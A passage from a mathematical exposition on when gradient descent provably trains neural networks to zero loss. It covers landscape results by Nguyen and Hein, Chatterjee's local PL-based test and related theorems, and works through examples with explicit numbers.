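Gori and Tesi conceded about the second condition that "it is quite hard to understand its practical meaning", since it involves derivatives at a point not yet known. The condition holds automatically if the extended inputs are linearly independent (rank(X̃) = n), which is possible for n up to d + 1 because of the bias.

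Nguyen and Hein proved that case for a wider class of activations, including tanh, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and softplus, and for other losses. Their proof passes a zero forward through the network:

1. At a stationary point, linear independence makes the derivatives of the loss with respect to all first-layer pre-activations zero, on every example.
2. Suppose these derivatives are zero at layer k. By the chain rule they equal W_{k+1}ᵀδ times positive slopes, where δ is the vector of derivatives at layer k + 1. So W_{k+1}ᵀδ = 0, and since W_{k+1} has rank m_{k+1}, δ = 0.
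3. At the output layer the derivative is a positive slope times a multiple of the residual, so the residual is zero.

The rank condition requires that the layers never widen after the first hidden layer. For one output, the condition on the last layer is that the output weights are not all zero, as in the two-layer calculation. Matrices of lower rank form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn from any distribution with a density avoid them with probability one. Nguyen and Hein conjectured that low-rank points are never spurious local minima, because each has full-rank matrices nearby that offer more ways to lower the loss.

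### One layer with about n neurons

For data with n > d + 1, Nguyen and Hein move the independence requirement to a hidden layer k. If the features at that layer, extended by a column of ones, have rank n, the same forward argument starts there. A stationary point is then a global minimum if rank(W_l) = m_l for every l ≥ k + 2. When m_k ≥ n − 1, the extended features have rank n for almost all weights because the activation is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. The determinants used to check the rank are then analytic functions of the weights, and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

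Their main theorem is also meant to cover stationary points at which the features are dependent. It assumes m_k ≥ n − 1, the same rank condition on the later matrices, and non-degeneracy, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights of layer k + 1, possibly together with later layers, is invertible. The implicit function theorem then gives nearby points with independent features and zero gradient in the upper layers. Those points are global minima, and by continuity so is the original one.

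Non-degeneracy is a severe restriction because it can hold only if m_k is exactly n − 1. If layer k has n or more neurons, each neuron in layer k + 1 has more than n incoming weights, counting the bias. Some change to those weights then leaves the neuron's pre-activation unchanged on all n examples, so the loss is flat in that direction and the matrix of second derivatives is not invertible. With 1,000 examples, the theorem covers a layer of 999 neurons but not one of 1,000. For wider layers, only the statement about independent features applies.

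*Optimization Landscape and Expressivity of Deep CNNs* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) extends the approach to convolutional networks in which one layer has more neurons than there are training examples. Neither paper tracks how the weights change during training. Nguyen's later proof for networks with one wide layer does, by showing that the features stay independent throughout training.

The conjecture that every local minimum is global is false for wide networks. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, constructed sigmoid networks of arbitrary width with spurious local minima. The saddle argument above rules out such minima for two-layer networks with linearly independent inputs, so the counterexamples must use more layers or linearly dependent inputs.

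### What the landscape leaves open

A theorem may show that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum. The excluded set contains every stationary point with positive loss, so the theorem constrains the outcome of training only if training cannot end in that set. Training can end in a set of measure zero, because the global minima of an overparameterised network typically form such a set and gradient descent routinely ends there.

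Petzka and Sminchisescu illustrate the danger with the function x²(1 − y²). On the segment x = 0, |y| < 1, its value is 0 and every point is a local minimum, although the function falls without limit where |y| > 1. The segment has measure zero in the plane, but gradient flow converges to it from a whole region of starting points. Starting at (0.1, 0.5), it ends at about (0, 0.503). A path can follow the segment past y = 1 and then descend without the function ever increasing, but gradient flow does not take it. Their spurious minima in wide networks lie in connected sets of this kind.

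They conclude from this that a proof for deep fully connected networks cannot rely on the loss surface alone and must also use the starting weights, the randomness of the algorithm or an assumption on the data. They consider their minima degenerate and expect a good random start to avoid them. For two-layer networks with linearly independent inputs, the risk of getting stuck is even smaller because the bad points are saddles with a direction of negative curvature.

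The weights may also diverge to infinity. The classical theorems on gradient descent guarantee that every limit point is stationary, which is vacuous if there is no limit point. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example (xyz − 1)², the loss of a three-layer network with identity activation and one example. It has no spurious local minima, but along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k) the loss falls towards 1 while the weights grow without bound. The loss is about 1.27 at k = 4 and about 1.002 at k = 100.

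Gradient flow never follows this sequence. It keeps the difference between the squares of any two weights constant, so if one weight grew without bound, all three would, and so would the loss. Liang and colleagues say it isn't clear whether practical algorithms diverge on such landscapes.

With a sigmoid activation, gradient flow can diverge even when the inputs are orthonormal. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 1 and −1, and one neuron f(x) = aσ(u·x). The sigmoid is always positive, so both predictions have the sign of a, and the loss stays above ½. The only stationary points have a = 0 and u_1 = u_2, and they are saddles, so the loss has no local minimum of any kind. Starting from a = 1 and u = (0, 0), the calculation goes as follows:

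1. The loss is 1.25. The residual on the first example is ½ and stays positive, so u_1 rises throughout.
2. The residual on the second example is negative, so u_2 falls throughout.
3. The output weight a cannot reach zero. Near a = 0 it grows at the rate σ(u_1) − σ(u_2), which is positive.
4. Since u_1 − u_2 keeps growing, the weights cannot approach a stationary point. They go to infinity, with u_2 falling roughly like −log t, and the loss tends to ½.

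Nguyen and Hein exclude this case by assuming that the loss attains its minimum, but the weights can still drift to infinity under that assumption. With a second neuron the network can fit both labels exactly, but two neurons that start with identical weights stay identical and drift to infinity as the single neuron does. With dependent inputs, a loss can lack a minimum for other reasons. *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (2022) treats a sigmoid neuron with biases on three one-coordinate inputs, where a sequence of ever larger weights fits one label exactly and predicts the average of the other two.

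One remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the weights. Liang and colleagues did this for binary classification and proved that every local minimum then classifies all training examples correctly. Their two-layer version needs n + 1 neurons with the activation max(t, 0)² and suitably small penalties. Because the penalty changes the objective, the result guarantees correct classification but not that the squared loss S reaches zero.

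Even if the weights stay bounded and the gradient never vanishes, the loss can level off above zero, because the PL ratio |∇S|²/S can be positive at every step and still tend to zero. For example, suppose step k multiplies the loss by 1 − 1/k², starting with k = 2. Every step reduces the loss, but the product of all the factors is ½, so the loss never falls below half its initial value.

### Almost every start, and almost a stationary point

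Yuqing Wang's 2026 paper *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* combines the stationary-point argument with an analysis of gradient descent's path, for networks much closer to those used in practice. It covers networks in which each block adds its output to its input. The blocks can be feedforward layers, convolutions or attention, with or without normalisation. They must be analytic, so tanh, GELU and softmax qualify but ReLU does not, and their values and derivatives may grow at most polynomially with the weights. The inputs must come from a joint distribution with a density, and the labels can be arbitrary.

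The theorem applies to pre-normalised transformers, the common design that normalises the data before each attention and feedforward block. Its only width condition is that the last feedforward block has more neurons than n times the output dimension. In Wang's set-up the inputs, hidden states and outputs all have dimension d, so the block needs more than nd neurons, which is over a million for 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. High-dimensional inputs therefore make the condition harder to meet, and the proof does not use their linear independence.

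The proof first shows that the tangent kernel is positive definite at every step. (With several outputs, H has one row for each output of each example.) It goes in three stages:

1. For almost all weights, Wang finds one set of hidden states for which the gradients of all the outputs are linearly independent. Because the blocks are analytic, the same holds for almost all hidden states, and hence for almost all inputs. This may require an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks.
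2. One step of gradient descent is a map from weights to weights. Apart from finitely many step sizes, the derivative of this map is invertible almost everywhere. So the starting points that one step sends into a given set of measure zero themselves have measure zero.
3. The same is true for two steps, three steps and so on, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. From almost every start, no iterate ever lands in the exceptional set, and λ_min(H) is positive at every step.

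Wang then has to keep the weights bounded, since the curvature of the loss is under control only in a bounded region. The tool is a local dissipative condition. It requires a stationary point w* and a constant ρ such that, within distance R of w*,

∇S(w) · (w − w*) ≥ −ρ |∇S(w)|² wherever |∇S(w)| > ε.

For a convex loss the left side is never negative, because a downhill step does not lead away from a minimum. The condition permits steps that lead away, but limits how far. One step of size η increases the squared distance to w* by at most η(2ρ + η)|∇S|². If the step size is at most (2 − δ)/β, where β bounds the curvature and δ is a margin between 0 and 2, the sum of η|∇S|² over all steps is at most 2S(w_0)/δ. For η ≤ 1 the weights therefore stay within

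R = √(|w_0 − w*|² + (4ρ + 2) S(w_0)/δ),

where ρ is non-negative.

For any fixed ε > 0, the condition always holds with ρ = R/ε, because within the ball |∇S · (w − w*)| is at most R|∇S|, which is at most (R/ε)|∇S|² where |∇S| exceeds ε. Substituting this ρ into the formula for R gives a quadratic equation with a positive solution, about 4S(w_0)/(δε) when ε is small. With S(w_0) = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the radius is about 400. As ε goes to zero, the radius grows without limit and the permitted step size shrinks, since β is a polynomial in quantities that grow with R. Wang's estimate that the step size depends on depth and on the narrow dimensions of the weight matrices, but not on the largest width, assumes a lower bound on ε and leaves the exponent unspecified.

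Under these conditions gradient descent reaches the region where |∇S| ≤ ε, and until then each step multiplies the loss by at most

1 − 4η(1 − ηβ/2) λ_min(H)/n,

with H taken at the current weights. Wang describes the end region as the neighbourhood of a stationary point, but a small gradient does not guarantee that a stationary point is near. The single sigmoid neuron satisfies the dissipative condition for every ε > 0. Its gradient tends to zero, while its distance from every stationary point tends to infinity. Nor does a small gradient guarantee a small loss, as the failing run of the one-neuron network from (1, −1) showed.

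Wang also proves that every stationary point outside the exceptional set is a global minimum, because λ_min(H) is positive there by the kernel bound. Every stationary point with positive loss therefore lies inside the exceptional set. The iterates avoid this set, but they may still approach a stationary point inside it, with λ_min(H) positive at every step but tending to zero, so Wang does not claim that gradient descent always reaches a global minimum.

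If the loss bound held for all steps, global convergence would follow whenever the values of λ_min(H) along the path had an infinite sum, for example if they fell no faster than 1/k at step k. The analytic-function argument cannot give such a rate, because it proves only that a determinant is nonzero, not how large it is. Wang suggests that a global result would need sharper conditions on the landscape or the randomness of stochastic gradient descent.

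## A local test for convergence from a given starting point

Wang's theorem gives no positive lower bound on λ_min(H) along the training path. A bound that holds only near the starting weights would be enough to prove convergence if training could never leave that neighbourhood. In a 2022 paper, revised in February 2026, Chatterjee gave a simple condition under which training stays there. The condition compares the initial loss with the lower bound in that neighbourhood.

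Let f be any function of the weights that is never negative and has continuous second derivatives. The training loss S is the case of interest, but the theorem does not involve networks. For a starting point w0 and a radius r > 0, the local PL constant α(w0, r) is the smallest value (strictly, the infimum) of

|∇f(w)|²/f(w)

over the points w within distance r of w0 at which f is not zero. The test asks whether some radius r satisfies

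4 f(w0) < r² α(w0, r).

If one does, gradient flow from w0 stays within distance r of w0 and converges to a point w* with f(w*) = 0. Writing α for α(w0, r), the theorem also gives the speed:

f(w(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) f(w0) and |w(t) − w*| ≤ r e^(−αt/2).

Passing the test proves that f has a zero w* within distance r, so the existence of w* does not have to be assumed. For a training loss, this means that some weights in the ball fit every example exactly. A function such as x² + 1, whose smallest value is positive, therefore fails the test from every starting point and at every radius. So does the loss of a network with fewer parameters than examples, for almost all labels.

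### Why the path cannot leave the ball

The proof bounds the length of the path. As long as the path stays inside the ball, |∇f|² ≥ αf, and the argument runs as follows:

1. As with the global PL inequality, df/dt = −|∇f|² ≤ −αf, so f decays at least as fast as e^(−αt).
2. The square root of f falls at the rate |∇f|²/(2√f). Since |∇f| ≥ √α·√f, this rate is at least (√α/2)|∇f|.
3. |∇f| is the speed at which the weights move. Integrating step 2 over time shows that the path's length so far is at most 2(√f(w0) − √f(w(t)))/√α, and hence at most 2√(f(w0)/α).
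4. The test makes this length smaller than r. If the path ever reached the edge of the ball, it would have travelled at least r by the first moment it did so, which contradicts step 3. It therefore never reaches the edge, and steps 1 to 3 hold for all time.
5. Applying step 3 from time t onwards, the remaining length is at most 2√(f(w(t))/α), which is below r e^(−αt/2). The weights therefore converge, and f is zero at the limit.

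The 4 in the test comes from squaring the 2 in step 3. Du and colleagues avoided the circularity in their proof in the same way. Chatterjee derives the length bound from step 1 and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which takes slightly longer and gives the same constant.

### The version for gradient descent

A finite step can overshoot, so the theorem for gradient descent spends part of the slack in the test on the error of each step. Let ρ = 2√(f(w0)/α)/r, which is below 1 exactly when the test holds, and choose any ε between 0 and 1 − ρ. Let L_1 be the largest absolute value of any first partial derivative of f within distance r of w0, and L_2 the largest absolute value of any second partial derivative within distance 2r. With p parameters, the step size η must satisfy

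η ≤ r/(L_1√p) and η ≤ 2ε/(L_2 p).

The first bound limits each step to length at most r, so a step that starts in the ball ends within 2r of its center, where L_2 bounds the curvature. The second ensures that each step lowers f by at least (1 − ε)η|∇f|². The step lengths then sum to at most ρr/(1 − ε), which is less than r, so the iterates stay in the ball. They converge to a zero of f, and each step multiplies f by at most 1 − (1 − ε)αη.

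The factor p makes the permitted step size very small for large models. For f = x_1² + … + x_p², gradient descent converges for every η below 1, but the theorem covers only steps below 1/p. The quantity L_2 p is a crude upper bound on β, the largest curvature of f in any direction, and the same proof works with β in place of L_2 p.

Both theorems need second derivatives, so they do not cover ReLU networks. Chatterjee expects the result for gradient flow to extend to many non-smooth functions, but thinks an equally clean result for gradient descent would need additional tools.

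### Two functions of one variable

For f(x) = x², the ratio is (2x)²/x² = 4 everywhere, so α = 4 for any ball and the test becomes 4x0² < 4r². This holds exactly when r exceeds |x0|, the distance from the starting point to the zero of f. The 4 on the left cannot be replaced by a smaller constant. With 3, for example, the test would pass for x0 = 1 and r = 0.9, although the interval from 0.1 to 1.9 contains no zero.

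The gradient-descent version can also be exact here. From x0 = 1 with r = 2, ρ is ½ and ε can be ⅓. Then L_1 = 6 and L_2 = 2, and both bounds on the step equal ⅓. With a step of ⅓, the theorem guarantees that f shrinks by a factor of at least 9 per step. Each step takes x to x/3, so f shrinks by a factor of exactly 9.

The function f(x) = (x² − 1)² has two zeros, at 1 and −1, and a stationary point at 0 where f = 1. From any positive x0, gradient flow goes to 1. The derivative is 4x(x² − 1), so the ratio is 16x². On a ball of radius r < x0 around x0, the ratio is smallest at the left end, which gives α = 16(x0 − r)². Taking square roots, the test becomes

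|x0² − 1| < 2r(x0 − r).

The right side is largest at r = x0/2, where it equals x0²/2. A radius r ≥ x0 fails the test because the ball then contains 0, so α = 0. Some radius therefore passes exactly when |x0² − 1| < x0²/2, that is, when x0² lies between 2/3 and 2, or x0 between about 0.82 and 1.41.

| Start x0 | 4f(x0) | Largest possible r²α | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.06 | fails |
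| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.66 | passes |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 2.07 | passes |
| 3 | 256 | 81 | fails |

The test is thus sufficient but not necessary. From 0.5, it fails because any ball around 0.5 that reaches the zero at 1 also reaches the stationary point at 0, even though the path itself moves away from 0 and the ratio along it never drops below 4. From 3, the test fails even though the ball that just reaches the zero contains no stationary point with positive loss. Step 3 of the proof applies the lowest ratio in the ball to the whole path. For r = 2 that ratio is 16, which bounds the length by 4, while the true distance is 2.

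When several radii pass, the smallest gives the best guarantee. Starting from 1.2, r = 0.6 passes with α = 5.76, and r = 0.23 passes with α of about 15. The loss actually falls at a rate of at least 16 along this path. The guarantee for gradient descent is even looser. With r = 0.6, ε = 0.35 and the largest step the step-size conditions allow, about 0.011, the theorem guarantees a hundredfold fall in f after 113 steps, but gradient descent needs only 22.

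The one-neuron network with loss (1 − au)² shows the same pattern. Its ratio is 4(a² + u²), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The test fails from (1, −1), where gradient flow gets stuck, but also from (1, 0), where gradient flow reaches zero loss. From (a, u) = (A, 0), the starting loss is 1 and the largest value of r²α over r is A⁴/4, so the test passes when A > 2. Chatterjee also uses a large output weight to pass the test on deep networks of fixed width.

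### The test for a squared loss, and its relatives

Computing α directly means minimising a ratio over a ball in p dimensions, which is rarely feasible. For the squared loss, the bound |∇S|²/S ≥ (4/n) λ_min(H) helps. Let J again be the n × p matrix whose rows are the output gradients, and let s be the smallest value in the ball of its smallest singular value, so that λ_min(H) ≥ s² there. Inserting α ≥ 4s²/n and S = |z|²/n into the test cancels n, and the test holds whenever

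|z(0)| < r s.

Earlier theorems have the same form but require larger radii. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need the singular-value bound on a ball of radius 4|z(0)|/s. Liu and colleagues use the name PL* for the inequality |∇f|² ≥ μf on a chosen set, and α is the largest μ for which it holds on a ball. For a squared loss whose kernel satisfies λ_min(H) ≥ μ, their theorem requires a ball of radius 2Λ|z(0)|/μ, where Λ bounds the largest singular value of J. Suppose that |z(0)| = 1 and that all singular values of J lie between 1 and 10. Chatterjee's test then works with any radius above 1, while Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem requires 4 and Liu and colleagues' requires 20. A smaller ball contains fewer points where the bound must hold, and it can also increase s, which is a minimum over the ball, and so reduce the required radius further.

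PL* alone does not keep the path inside the ball, so a theorem must also relate the radius to the starting loss. Liu and colleagues do this through their formula for the radius, and they prove, rather than assume, that the ball contains a solution. They expect PL* to hold over most of the weight space when p > n, because the weights at which H is singular typically form a set of dimension n − 1. For networks with slightly too few parameters, they propose a weaker condition that must hold only where the loss exceeds some ε and that guarantees the loss falls quickly to ε.

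A global PL inequality implies that the test passes from every starting point, since α then has a fixed positive lower bound and r can be as large as needed. Passing from one starting point does not imply the global inequality. For example, the function (x² − 1)² passes the test from x = 1.2 but violates the global inequality at x = 0.

The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, or KL inequality, is weaker than a PL inequality. Around a stationary point w̄, its usual form is

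|∇f(w)| ≥ c |f(w) − f(w̄)|^θ, with c > 0 and θ at least ½ and below 1.

The Łojasiewicz inequality compares f with its value at w̄, which need not be zero. For example, (x² − 1)² satisfies it near x = 0 with θ = ½, although f(0) = 1. The inequality can therefore prove convergence to a stationary point without showing that the point is a global minimum. It also allows convergence slower than exponential. The function x⁴ satisfies it with θ = ¾, and the loss under gradient flow falls to zero at a rate of order 1/t². The local test fails for x⁴ from every start, because passing it would imply an exponential rate.

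Lazy training is a special case. If a smooth model's output is zero at the start and its tangent kernel is positive definite there, then by continuity s is positive on some ball of radius r. Multiplying the output by a constant C multiplies s by C but leaves |z(0)| unchanged, since every initial residual equals its label. The test therefore passes once C exceeds |z(0)|/(rs), which recovers the theorem of Chizat and colleagues for gradient flow. As C grows, the test passes on smaller balls, within which the kernel hardly changes.

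But the test does not require the kernel to stay nearly constant. It sets a lower bound on the ratio but no upper bound, and the lower bound can be well below the starting value. In the second example, the radius x0/2 lets the ratio fall to a quarter of its starting value. Similarly, Liu and colleagues prove PL* for wide networks that apply a non-linear function to their output, even though the kernel of such a network is generally not close to constant.

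Chatterjee claims only that his criterion has not appeared before "in this exact form". He writes that the proof closely resembles the classical trapping argument of Łojasiewicz and that the criterion is related to results in non-smooth analysis. The comparison supports this narrow claim, since the local inequality and the trapped path were both known. His contribution is a short condition with the best possible constant that applies to any smooth non-negative function.

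### Random batches

Chatterjee's theorems do not cover stochastic gradient descent, in which the random choice of examples can push the weights out of any ball. An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, keep his test and add three assumptions:

1. The random error in the gradient averages to zero, and its mean square is at most a constant times the loss. The noise therefore vanishes at a perfect fit, where every example's own gradient is zero.
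2. The test holds on a ball of radius R > 1, and in the outermost shell of that ball, of thickness 1, the loss is at least some M > 0.
3. The starting loss lies below a threshold that depends on the failure probability δ one accepts.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all iterates then stay within distance R − 1 of the start. If they do, the loss goes to zero at a linear rate and the weights converge. While the iterates remain inside, the expected loss shrinks by a fixed factor per step. To get out, an iterate must either jump across the shell, which takes a step of length at least 1, or land in the shell, where the loss is at least M. Both become less likely as the loss shrinks, and the sum of their probabilities over all steps is small. This guarantee is probabilistic, whereas full gradient descent is certain to converge.

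The second assumption is a poor match for overparameterised networks, because the surface of weights that fit the data perfectly can pass through the shell. An and Lu acknowledge that Chatterjee's networks may have such flat sets of minima, and they verify the assumption only on a restricted set of weights, which they call somewhat artificial. On that set, the first-layer pre-activations and all later weights are positive and the later biases are not negative, so the network's output is positive on every example except at the starting weights. Their verification therefore excludes any data set with a negative label. It also does not prove that training stays in the set.

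Liu and colleagues had already proved a local result for stochastic gradient descent without the shell. If a sum of smooth losses satisfies PL* on a large enough ball, the iterates converge at a linear rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The required radius is proportional to n/δ, so reducing the failure probability from 10% to 1% requires PL* to hold on a ball ten times as wide.

An and Lu also ask whether noise that is merely bounded would suffice if the steps shrink like 1/k^q, with ½ < q ≤ 1. If the iterates stay in the ball, the expected loss falls only like 1/k^q, too slowly for their argument to rule out an escape. They construct an example in which the iterates leave the ball with probability one by rotating every random error into the same direction. Given the past, the error then no longer averages to zero and acts as a steady push. The example therefore does not settle what happens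 with ordinary random batches, whose errors partly cancel.

### When the kernel is singular

A lower bound on λ_min(H) covers every possible residual, but training has only one residual at a time. *Convergence beyond the over-parameterized regime using Rayleigh quotients* (Robin, Scaman and Lelarge, 2022) uses this difference to prove convergence. The Rayleigh quotient of H at the residual z is zᵀHz/|z|², the factor in the formula for |∇S|²/S that λ_min(H) bounds from below. This quotient can stay positive even when λ_min(H) is zero.

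For example, the linear model f(x) = wx with inputs 1 and 2 has a kernel with entries 1, 2, 2 and 4. Its eigenvalues are 5 and 0, and the zero arises because the model has one parameter and two examples. If the labels are 1 and 2, the residual is always a multiple of (1, 2), the eigenvector with eigenvalue 5. The PL ratio is then 10 everywhere, and gradient flow converges to a perfect fit. If both labels are 1, no weight fits them, and training ends with the residual (0.4, −0.2), which lies along the other eigenvector. A guarantee of a perfect fit with fewer parameters than examples must therefore use information about the labels.

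Chatterjee's definition of α already allows for this, because it uses the actual gradient rather than λ_min(H). Robin and colleagues add tools for bounding the quotient. They apply these tools to a model whose single parameter moves it along a figure-eight curve of linear functions, trained on data that lie on one line. Although the kernel has rank one, gradient flow still converges to zero loss at a linear rate. The rate depends on how the parameter traces the curve, and the factor that sets the guaranteed rate is 0.5 for one parameterisation and about 0.004 for another.

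Their result for two-layer networks allows infinitely many examples, so that the loss is an average over a whole distribution. They prove that a wide enough network satisfies, with high probability and up to a small error ε,

|∇f(w)| ≥ (f(w) − ε)/(|w − w0| + c)

on a ball around the start. As they point out, a KL inequality on a ball does not by itself guarantee convergence to arbitrarily small loss. If the gradient norm were at least f/c, for example, the bound on the path length would be c·log(f(w0)/f(w)), which grows without limit as f goes to zero, so no ball would be certain to hold the path.

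The argument works here because the constant c does not depend on the radius of the ball. Ignoring ε, the path can travel at most c(f(w0)/f − 1) before the loss falls to f. One can therefore fix a target loss, work out the radius it requires, and only then choose the width. However, the guaranteed loss falls slowly, like t^(−1/3), so guaranteeing a loss ten times smaller takes a thousand times as long. The required number of neurons is finite, but Robin and colleagues describe it as very large.

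### Assuming that training stays in the region

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, derive a local PL inequality for a network of finite width from the tangent kernel at a single point. They suppose that the kernel, divided by n, has smallest eigenvalue λ_0 > 0 at the start. If this scaled kernel changes by at most K per unit of distance within a region of radius r around the start, and Kr < λ_0, its smallest eigenvalue stays above λ_0 − Kr throughout the region. Gradient descent with a small fixed step then converges at a linear rate if all iterates stay in the region.

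Chatterjee proves this last condition from the starting loss, whereas Aich and colleagues assume it. The region comes from their earlier work, which guarantees that the iterates stay inside it only for step sizes that shrink like t^(−1/3). Their theorem states only that the loss converges to its lowest value in the region, but its assumptions imply that this value is zero, because the kernel bound makes the loss shrink by a fixed factor at every step.

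The experiments tested this account on 11,982 images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, using networks with four hidden layers trained for 250 steps of full-batch gradient descent. They tracked the kernel on a fixed subset of 100 images.

| Width | Step size | Final distance from start | Smallest kernel eigenvalue, start → end | Final loss (half of S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.174 | 0.079 → 0.062 | 0.049 |
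| 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.870 | 0.148 → 0.025 | 0.065 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 0.158 | 0.148 → 0.109 | 0.053 |

At width 1,024, the step size that had worked at width 512 moved the weights far from their starting point within about 50 steps, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue fell by 83%. Halving the step size cut the final drift from 1.870 to 0.158. This also halved the training time, but that alone would not explain a twelvefold drop, so the larger step was probably too large for the curvature of the wider network. This is one pair of runs with one random seed, but it shows that whether training stays local can depend on the step size as much as on the width.

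The experiments are weaker evidence for the guaranteed rate. The smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix cannot exceed that of any of its diagonal blocks. For the width-512 network, the smallest eigenvalue on all 11,982 images, divided by n, is therefore at most 100 × 0.079/11,982, or about 0.0007. At a step size of 0.001, the theorem guarantees at best that the loss halves about once every million steps. In the run, the gap between the loss and its final value shrank by about 1.5% per step between steps 20 and 200. But that gap goes to zero by construction, and the loss was still well above zero when training stopped.

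## Convergence of a deep network whose width does not grow with the data

The local test is useful for neural networks only if some starting weights pass it. Chatterjee constructed such weights for networks of any depth and any fixed widths, provided the inputs are linearly independent.

### The theorem

The network has L ≥ 2 weight layers, hidden layers of m_1, …, m_{L−1} neurons, and one output without an activation. The theorem has three conditions:

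1. The inputs are linearly independent, so λ_X is positive.
2. Every activation is twice continuously differentiable, has a positive slope everywhere, and is zero at zero.
3. Training begins from a positive initialisation. The first-layer weights W_1 and all biases are zero, every entry of W_2, …, W_{L−1} is strictly positive, and every entry of the output weights W_L is at least A.

If A is large enough, gradient flow converges at a linear rate to weights that fit every example exactly, whatever the labels. Gradient descent does the same if its fixed step size is small enough. All layers are trained, and each hidden layer can have as few as one neuron.

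Tanh and the smooth leaky ReLU qualify, as do the sigmoid and softplus if we subtract their values at zero. The ReLU does not qualify because it has a corner at zero and is flat for negative inputs. GELU and SiLU, which are common in current language models, are smooth but decrease for some negative inputs, so they don't qualify either.

### Why large output weights pass the test

The test requires 4S(w0) < r²α(w0, r) for some radius r. Raising A increases the right side without changing the left. Let δ be the smallest entry of W_2, …, W_{L−1}, and set r = δ/2.

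1. At the start every first-layer pre-activation is zero, so every hidden neuron outputs zero and the network predicts zero on every example. The starting loss is therefore Y, the mean of the y_i², whatever the value of A.
2. Within distance r of the start, all the weights along the paths that make up the downstream factor q_r are still positive, so no two paths can cancel.
3. Inside the ball the hidden weights are at least r and the output weights at least A − r. Let c_ℓ be the smallest slope that the activation of layer ℓ can have there. Since m_2 × … × m_{L−1} paths leave each first-layer neuron, every downstream factor is at least (A − r) r^(L−2) (m_2 ⋯ m_{L−1})(c_1 ⋯ c_{L−1}).
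4. By the split inequality, α(w0, r) is at least 4λ_X m_1 times the square of that number.

Inserting this into the test gives the condition

(A − r)² > Y / [λ_X m_1 r^(2L−2) (m_2 ⋯ m_{L−1})² (c_1 ⋯ c_{L−1})²].

The right side does not depend on A, because the slopes c_ℓ depend on the hidden layers' pre-activations, which the output weights do not affect. A large enough A therefore satisfies the condition.

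Positivity matters in step 2 because weights of mixed sign can cancel even when none of them is small. For example, if a first-layer neuron feeds two later neurons with weights 1 and −1, and the later neurons have equal slopes and equal output weights, the first-layer neuron's downstream factor is zero.

Starting the first layer at zero matters in step 1. With fixed non-zero first-layer weights, the starting predictions would grow in proportion to A and the starting loss roughly in proportion to A². Both sides of the test would then grow at the same rate, so increasing A would help little.

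### Why the zero layer does not stall training

The one-neuron network gets stuck when both its weights are zero, but this network starts with only one layer at zero, so its gradient need not vanish. The starting residuals equal the labels, so the gradient with respect to first-layer neuron r is −(2/n) Σ y_i q_r(x_i, w0) x_i. Because the q_r are positive and the inputs are linearly independent, this sum vanishes only if all labels are zero.

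The gradients with respect to W_2, …, W_L vanish at the start because each contains the output of the previous layer, which is zero. The first step therefore changes only W_1 and the biases, and the later weights start to move at the second step. If W_2 were zero instead of W_1, W_2 would move at the first step and W_1 would start to move at the second. But the proof would not work, because it bounds the kernel through the first-layer downstream factors, which would all be zero at the start.

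An and Lu seem to have overlooked the first-layer gradient when they justified restricting the weights in their version for random batches. They argue that training can be assumed to stay where the first-layer pre-activations are clearly positive, because otherwise the gradient becomes small and training stops. But their calculation covers only the gradients with respect to W_2, …, W_L. The first-layer gradient stays large when the pre-activations are near zero, which is where training starts.

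### How large the output weights must be

Consider a network with L = 3, two hidden layers of five neurons, and hidden weights of 0.5, so that r = 0.25. Suppose that λ_X = 1, Y = 1, and every slope is at least 0.1. The denominator of the condition is then

1 × 5 × 0.25⁴ × 5² × (0.1 × 0.1)² ≈ 0.0000488.

Its inverse is 20,480, whose square root is 143.1, so the condition holds for A above 143.4. When A ≥ 2r, A − r is at least A/2, so a simpler sufficient threshold is A_0 = 2 × 143.1, or about 286.

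This threshold varies a lot with the set-up:

- With one neuron per hidden layer, 143 becomes 1,600. With ten neurons per layer, it becomes 51.
- Each further hidden layer of five neurons multiplies it by 8.
- Starting the hidden weights at 2 instead of 0.5 reduces it to about 10.
- It grows like 1/√λ_X. For 1,000 random examples with d = 4,000, λ_X is about 1 and the threshold stays near 143. It is about 350 at d = 2,000, 2,900 at d = 1,100, and 260,000 at d = 1,000.

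The radius δ/2 is the best choice for L = 3, but not for deeper networks. The hidden weights in a ball of radius r are at least δ − r, so the best radius maximises r(δ − r)^(L−2), which gives r = δ/(L − 1). For L = 10, this radius gives a threshold about 22 times lower than r = δ/2 does.

A smaller radius matters even more for tanh, whose slope vanishes for large pre-activations. Chatterjee's proof bounds the first-layer pre-activations by δ times the input dimension times the largest input coordinate, plus δ. For d = 1,000, coordinates up to 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 500, where the slope of tanh is around 10⁻⁴³⁴. A ball of radius 0.03 limits the pre-activations to 0.95, where the slope is 0.45. The theorem only needs some A to exist, so it holds with either radius, but the A from the original estimate would be unusable.

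The figure of 143 is also too high for the example it was calculated for. Suppose the data are ten orthogonal inputs of length √10, which gives λ_X = 1, with five labels of 1 and five of −1, and the activation is the smooth leaky ReLU with smallest slope 0.1. At the start every slope is 0.55 rather than the minimum of 0.1, so each downstream factor is A × 5 × 0.5 × 0.55² = 0.756A and the ratio |∇S|²/S is 11.4A².

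For A = 10, the slopes inside a ball of radius r = 0.3 stay above 0.34 in the first hidden layer and 0.28 in the second. The weights cannot all fall by 0.3 at once, because 0.3 limits their combined movement. Together these bounds give α ≥ 90, so r²α is at least 8.1, which exceeds the 4 that the test requires.

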